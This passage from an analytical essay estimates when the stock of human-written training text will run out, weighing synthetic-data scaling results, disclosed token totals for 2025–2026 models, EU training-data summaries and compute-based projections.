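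Mathematics gives a more hopeful picture, though over a narrow range. Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, picked out mathematical pages from the web, combined ideas from several pages into new questions and had language models write the answers. They then continued training existing models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters on the results. The error rate on MATH, a set of competition problems, followed

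error = B/(D_l + D^β) + E

where D is the number of synthetic tokens and D_l represents what the model had already learned about the subject. With 4.5 billion synthetic tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 71.3% of the problems and the 3-billion-parameter model solved 60.0%, both close to the predictions.

The abstract reports that improvement levels off near 300 billion tokens, but this plateau is extrapolated to 67 times the largest dataset used in any run. There is also reason to distrust the curves that far out, because they put the 8-billion-parameter model slightly ahead of the smaller model at 300 billion tokens (81.6% against 80.9%) but behind it at 4 trillion (83.2% against 84.4%). The smaller model might really have a higher ceiling, but it is more likely that errors in the fit grow as the curves are extended further beyond the data.

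If the plateau is taken at face value, mathematics could usefully absorb synthetic data equal to a thousandth of the effective stock. Qin, Dong and colleagues filtered the pages using a list of 126 academic disciplines. If every discipline could absorb 300 billion synthetic tokens as good as human text, the total would be 38 trillion tokens, which would delay exhaustion by less than two months. The experiment did not compare synthetic tokens with extra human text, so the value of each token is unknown. Qin, Dong and colleagues presented the method as a source of data for the stage after pretraining, where it would improve a model without making the web last longer.

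### What the multipliers would do to the date

The next table shows how multiplying the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens would move the exhaustion date from the beginning of 2028. The dates are new calculations, not Epoch AI's.

| Multiplier | Datasets grow 2.4-fold a year | Datasets grow 2.7-fold a year | Closest support | Scale of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | mid-2028 | mid-2028 | Kim and colleagues, in addition to repetition | 300 million parameters, 200 million human tokens |
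| 2 | late 2028 | late 2028 | Roberts and colleagues, with scarce text (calculated from their fit) | 3 billion parameters, 5 billion human tokens |
| 5 | late 2029 | mid-2029 | Roberts and colleagues, with plentiful text; low end of Kang and colleagues | 22 billion parameters, 74 billion tokens; both extrapolated |
| 10 | mid-2030 | early 2030 | High end of Kang and colleagues; second fit by Roberts and colleagues | extrapolation only |

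The evidence best supports a multiplier of 1.5 to 2, which would leave the exhaustion date in 2028. Multipliers of 5 and 10 come from comparisons with natural text used only once in training, but the forecast's 300 trillion tokens already include an adjustment for repetition. Rephrasing partly replaces repetition. Kimi Team, for example, used ten rephrased versions instead of ten epochs. Adjusting fully for both would therefore overestimate the stock.

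Even the smaller multipliers have not been shown to hold at the scale of the forecasts. The compute-optimal model for 300 trillion tokens would have nearly 700 times as many parameters as the largest model in these experiments and would train on about 4,000 times as much text. If the prediction by Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis is right, the multiplier at that size would be close to 1.

Limited compute could also delay the benefit of synthetic data until after human text has run out. If rephrasing still took 39 synthetic tokens to replace one human token, as it did for Kim and colleagues, doubling the effective stock would require nearly 12 quadrillion synthetic tokens. Training a model with 15 trillion parameters on all of them would take about 10³⁰ FLOP, roughly 20 times the compute at which Villalobos and colleagues expect human text to run out. If compute grew fivefold a year, developers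 would have that much about two years later. At the better rate of 14 synthetic tokens per human token, the wait would still be more than a year.

Not all developers think they need synthetic text yet. Microsoft AI (2026) trained its model MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens of human-written data and deliberately left synthetic data out of pretraining. That is less than a third of the roughly 100 trillion tokens of usable web text in the 2024 forecast, so Microsoft had enough human text to do this, but a developer who needed several times as much would not.

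## What developers have disclosed since, and how the forecasts compare

Microsoft's 30 trillion tokens is well below what the 2024 forecast implied for the largest datasets of 2026. If the largest datasets grew 2.4-fold a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, they would reach 36 trillion in April 2025, 86 trillion in April 2026 and about 150 trillion in December 2026.

### Published token totals

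The extrapolation was almost exactly right for the first year. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Scout, trained on about 40 trillion tokens, and Alibaba released Qwen3, trained on 36 trillion. Totals published since then for other large models have been lower. The table compares each total with the trend in April of the same year.

| Model | Year | Training tokens, trillions | Share of the trend |
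|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 40 | 111% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2025 | 36 | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2025 | 22 | 61% |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 | 38% |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 2026 | 30 | 35% |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 28.5 | 33% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2026 | 20 | 23% |

If no developer had trained on more than Scout's 40 trillion tokens by December 2026, the largest dataset would have grown only about 1.5-fold a year since Llama 3. That is 0.16 orders of magnitude a year, well below Villalobos and colleagues' 95% interval of 0.27 to 0.48. At that pace, datasets would reach 300 trillion tokens in 2032, at the end of the forecast's 80% interval.

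But most of these developers have much less compute than OpenAI or Google, so a larger dataset could easily exist without appearing in the table. Some are also still using more text than before. DeepSeek's total, for example, more than doubled between V3 and V4.

### Why the totals no longer measure demand for human text

All these totals count tokens processed in training, so a page used twice counts twice. They also differ in how much synthetic text they include. Microsoft used none in pretraining, Moonshot AI added rephrased text for Kimi K2, and Alibaba reported that older Qwen models had generated trillions of tokens for Qwen3. The headline totals for the other models don't separate human text from synthetic text.

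To recover the number of distinct human tokens, H, from a total T, a forecaster needs to know the synthetic share s and the average number of epochs on the human text, e:

H = T(1 − s)/e

The next table applies this to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens. The shares and epochs are illustrative, not DeepSeek's.

| Synthetic share | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 4 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 trillion | 16.5 trillion | 8.3 trillion |
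| One third | 22 trillion | 11 trillion | 5.5 trillion |
| Two thirds | 11 trillion | 5.5 trillion | 2.8 trillion |

The highest result is 12 times the lowest, a gap equal to 2.8 years of growth on the historical trend. Microsoft's smaller total may therefore contain more human text than DeepSeek's.

Repetition distorts the comparison with the forecast less than synthetic text does. The effective stock of 300 trillion tokens already allows for training on the same text for several epochs, so it can reasonably be compared with a total that includes a few repeats, but it makes no allowance for synthetic tokens.

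This undermines the historical projection. Its trend comes from years when developers trained mainly on human text, so dataset growth was a good measure of growth in demand for it. Suppose a developer now stops adding human text at 30 trillion tokens and uses synthetic text to keep its total growing 2.4-fold a year. The total would pass 300 trillion in mid-2029, and a forecaster who compared it with the stock would wrongly conclude that human text had run out, because nine tenths of the dataset would be synthetic and the developer would have used less than a third of the roughly 100 trillion usable tokens on the web.

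A developer's total can also understate growth in its demand for human text. If it replaced synthetic or repeated text with new human pages, that demand would rise while the total stayed the same. The point where the two curves cross has a clear meaning only if the dataset curve excludes synthetic text, and few published totals allow that text to be removed.

### What the largest developers reveal

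The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), which covers OpenAI's newest flagship model, lists the amount of text as "more than 10 trillion tokens".

That is the highest of three bands on the form, above a middle band that runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion. Llama 3 would have been in the top band in 2024, as would a model trained on the entire effective stock. Maynard, who tracks these summaries, lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark in the same band. The bands for other media are just as uninformative. The top band for video starts at a million hours, which would hold only about 16 billion tokens of speech at the earlier rate of four or five tokens a second.

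OpenAI confirms that it trained Astra on synthetic text, images, audio and video. It generated some of this data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and used specialised models to fill gaps in languages, subjects and tasks where training data is scarce. It doesn't give the synthetic share, and the form has no question about it.

The form also lists human data that the forecasts left out of the public stock. OpenAI used conversations from products such as ChatGPT, subject to users' privacy settings, and data from private partners. It also worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real office work. The form gives no token counts for these sources, so they can't be added to the stock or subtracted from the total.

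The lack of detail is partly deliberate. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers report sizes on the form in broad ranges, and the form's level of detail is a compromise meant to protect trade secrets. Some developers provide less than the form requires. In *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group, describes the published summaries as vague and incomplete, and lists 46 models for which it found no summary.

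### Checking the compute projection

Compute provides a second check on the forecast. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). At 20 tokens per parameter, compute-optimal training with 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 18 trillion tokens.

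The true number could be lower because the compute limit also covers training after pretraining, as backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong. If half the compute went to that later stage, 13 trillion tokens would be compute-optimal for the rest. The number could also be higher, because mixture-of-experts models need more tokens per active parameter and because developers overtrain. At DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio of tokens to active parameters, 10²⁶ FLOP would be enough for 106 trillion tokens. A compute limit therefore doesn't set a useful limit on text unless the model's size is also known.

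Still, the disclosure considerably changed at least one outside estimate. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong commenter who tracks the scale of frontier training, had guessed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion tokens and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov revised the guess to about 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion tokens. The new figure is close to the totals DeepSeek and Microsoft have published. These are informed guesses about one family of models, but they show how much an outsider's estimate of a dataset can depend on a single assumption about compute.

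Anthropic may not be typical. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. Kaplan's statement also covers only most Claude models, so the largest may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

OpenAI's Astra was probably a much bigger training run. Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that it was OpenAI's largest ever and used more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas. If each chip did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which is plausible for recent Nvidia hardware, a 100-day run would use about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The speed and duration are assumptions, so the result could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

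The next table compares these runs with the forecast's path, which starts at GPT-4 and rises fivefold a year, reaching 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP around the start of 2028. The last column uses Nesov's ratio of 60 tokens per active parameter, close to the 55 that one scaling law for mixture-of-experts models implies.

| | Training compute, FLOP | Text at 20 tokens per parameter | Text at 60 tokens per parameter |
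|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 10²⁶ | 18 trillion | 32 trillion |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 41 trillion | 71 trillion |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 (rough estimate) | 9 × 10²⁶ | 55 trillion | 95 trillion |
| Forecast path, September 2026 | 5.6 × 10²⁷ | 137 trillion | 237 trillion |

Grok 4 was about four months behind the path when it came out, and on this estimate Astra was more than a year behind. The compute used in the largest training runs would have grown about threefold a year from GPT-4 to Astra, instead of fivefold.

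Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a similar delay. Each new generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue that pattern, but OpenAI made it much smaller. Astra, released 13 months after GPT-5, seems to have reached about the scale the pattern implied for GPT-5.

Even the forecast's starting point is uncertain, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute. Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. If estimates for other companies' models are also too high, the growth rates calculated from them could be too high or too low, depending on whether the error is larger for newer or older models.

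### What the 2022 forecast got wrong

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues forecast that high-quality text would run out in 2024. If anything, they underestimated how fast demand for data would grow. They expected the largest dataset to reach about 11 trillion tokens in mid-2024, but Llama 3's had already passed that in April. Epoch AI also projected that the largest training run of 2025 would use 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but Grok 4 used about six times as much.

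Training datasets grew as large as the estimated high-quality stock at roughly the forecast time. They then kept growing, although the forecast was based on the assumption that they would stop there. Microsoft's model is the clearest counterexample because synthetic text can't explain the size of its dataset. Training on 30 trillion human-written tokens would take almost three full passes over a stock of 11 trillion. The forecast was wrong because it underestimated how much text was good enough to train on.

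A narrower version of the 2022 claim may still have come true. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that books, scientific papers and code together came to at most about 9 trillion tokens, which is smaller than any dataset in the top band of the EU form. OpenAI or Google may therefore have already trained on every good book and paper it could obtain, but neither company has published anything that would reveal this.

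It's also too early to tell whether the 2024 forecast got the date right. Its 80% interval began in 2026, and no developer has announced that it has used all the public text. Such an announcement is unlikely, because a developer approaching the limit would probably add more synthetic text and treat its data sources as a trade secret.

### Is text still on course to run short before 2030?

The argument that human text could still run out rests on the largest training runs. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, Epoch AI argued that OpenAI kept GPT-5 small because it could get a competitive model faster by improving it after pretraining, and that its next flagship would probably be larger than GPT-4.5. That prediction was correct for GPT-6 Astra. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest model GPT-6 Astra*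 also reports plans to bring four times as much hardware online. A run four times Astra's size would take about 110 trillion tokens at the Chinchilla ratio, slightly more than the forecast's estimate of all the usable text on the web.

The next table starts from the rough estimate for Astra and shows when compute-optimal training would require 300 trillion tokens, assuming pretraining uses the whole compute budget.

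| Growth in compute | 20 tokens per parameter | 60 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year (the forecast) | late 2028 | early 2028 |
| Threefold a year (GPT-4 to Astra) | late 2029 | late 2028 |
| 2.5-fold a year | mid-2030 | early 2029 |

Human text would run out before 2030 in five of the six cases. One of those cases matches the forecast's original median of 2028, because the higher ratio of text to parameters makes up for the smaller budget. The stock could also be smaller than the forecast assumed. An estimate scaled up from the RefinedWeb dataset put the effective stock at only about 120 trillion tokens, and a run the size of Astra would use four fifths of that at 60 tokens per parameter.

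The argument that the pressure has eased is based on how developers use their compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimated that the compute used to train models to reason had grown about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. For an early version of OpenAI's o1, reasoning training probably took less than 10% as much compute as pretraining GPT-4o. Starting from 10%, reasoning training would catch up with pretraining in about five months at those rates. It couldn't keep growing that fast for long because it would soon take up the entire compute budget, but it could easily keep a large share.

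Developers also use a lot of compute for experiments, which don't count towards the final training run. Epoch AI noted that OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5.

Better algorithms are the other way to make progress without more text. McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to algorithms, and expected progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs don't get much bigger. Better algorithms affect the exhaustion date only if developers keep their runs small. A developer who adopts them but also uses ten times as much compute for pretraining still needs about three times as much text under the Chinchilla rule.

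Pretraining itself has kept improving. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a chart of pretraining loss for OpenAI's models, and Kaplan published one for Anthropic's a month later. Loss has fallen over time at both companies. Reasoning training can't explain this, since pretraining loss is measured before that stage. A shortage of text has therefore not stopped pretraining from improving, though the charts can't show whether the improvement came from more text, better text, larger models or better algorithms.

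The public evidence for 2025 and 2026 fits an easing of pressure on the stock of human text better than it fits the forecast. Published totals have stayed at or below 40 trillion tokens, most new Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and even a generous estimate for Astra is well below the projected path. But if compute growth slows to threefold a year and half of the compute goes to reasoning, the dates in the middle row of the table become only about eight months later, falling between mid-2029 and mid-2030. The stock would last well beyond that only if developers nearly stopped increasing the compute they spend on pretraining.

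Anthropic's next large run will be an early sign of whether they are doing so. Nesov expects the company to start pretraining a model larger than its current flagship in January 2027, after a delay, and guesses the run will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The forecast path gives 10²⁸ FLOP for that month. At Nesov's estimate, compute-optimal training would use 71 trillion tokens at the Chinchilla ratio and 122 trillion at 60 tokens per parameter.
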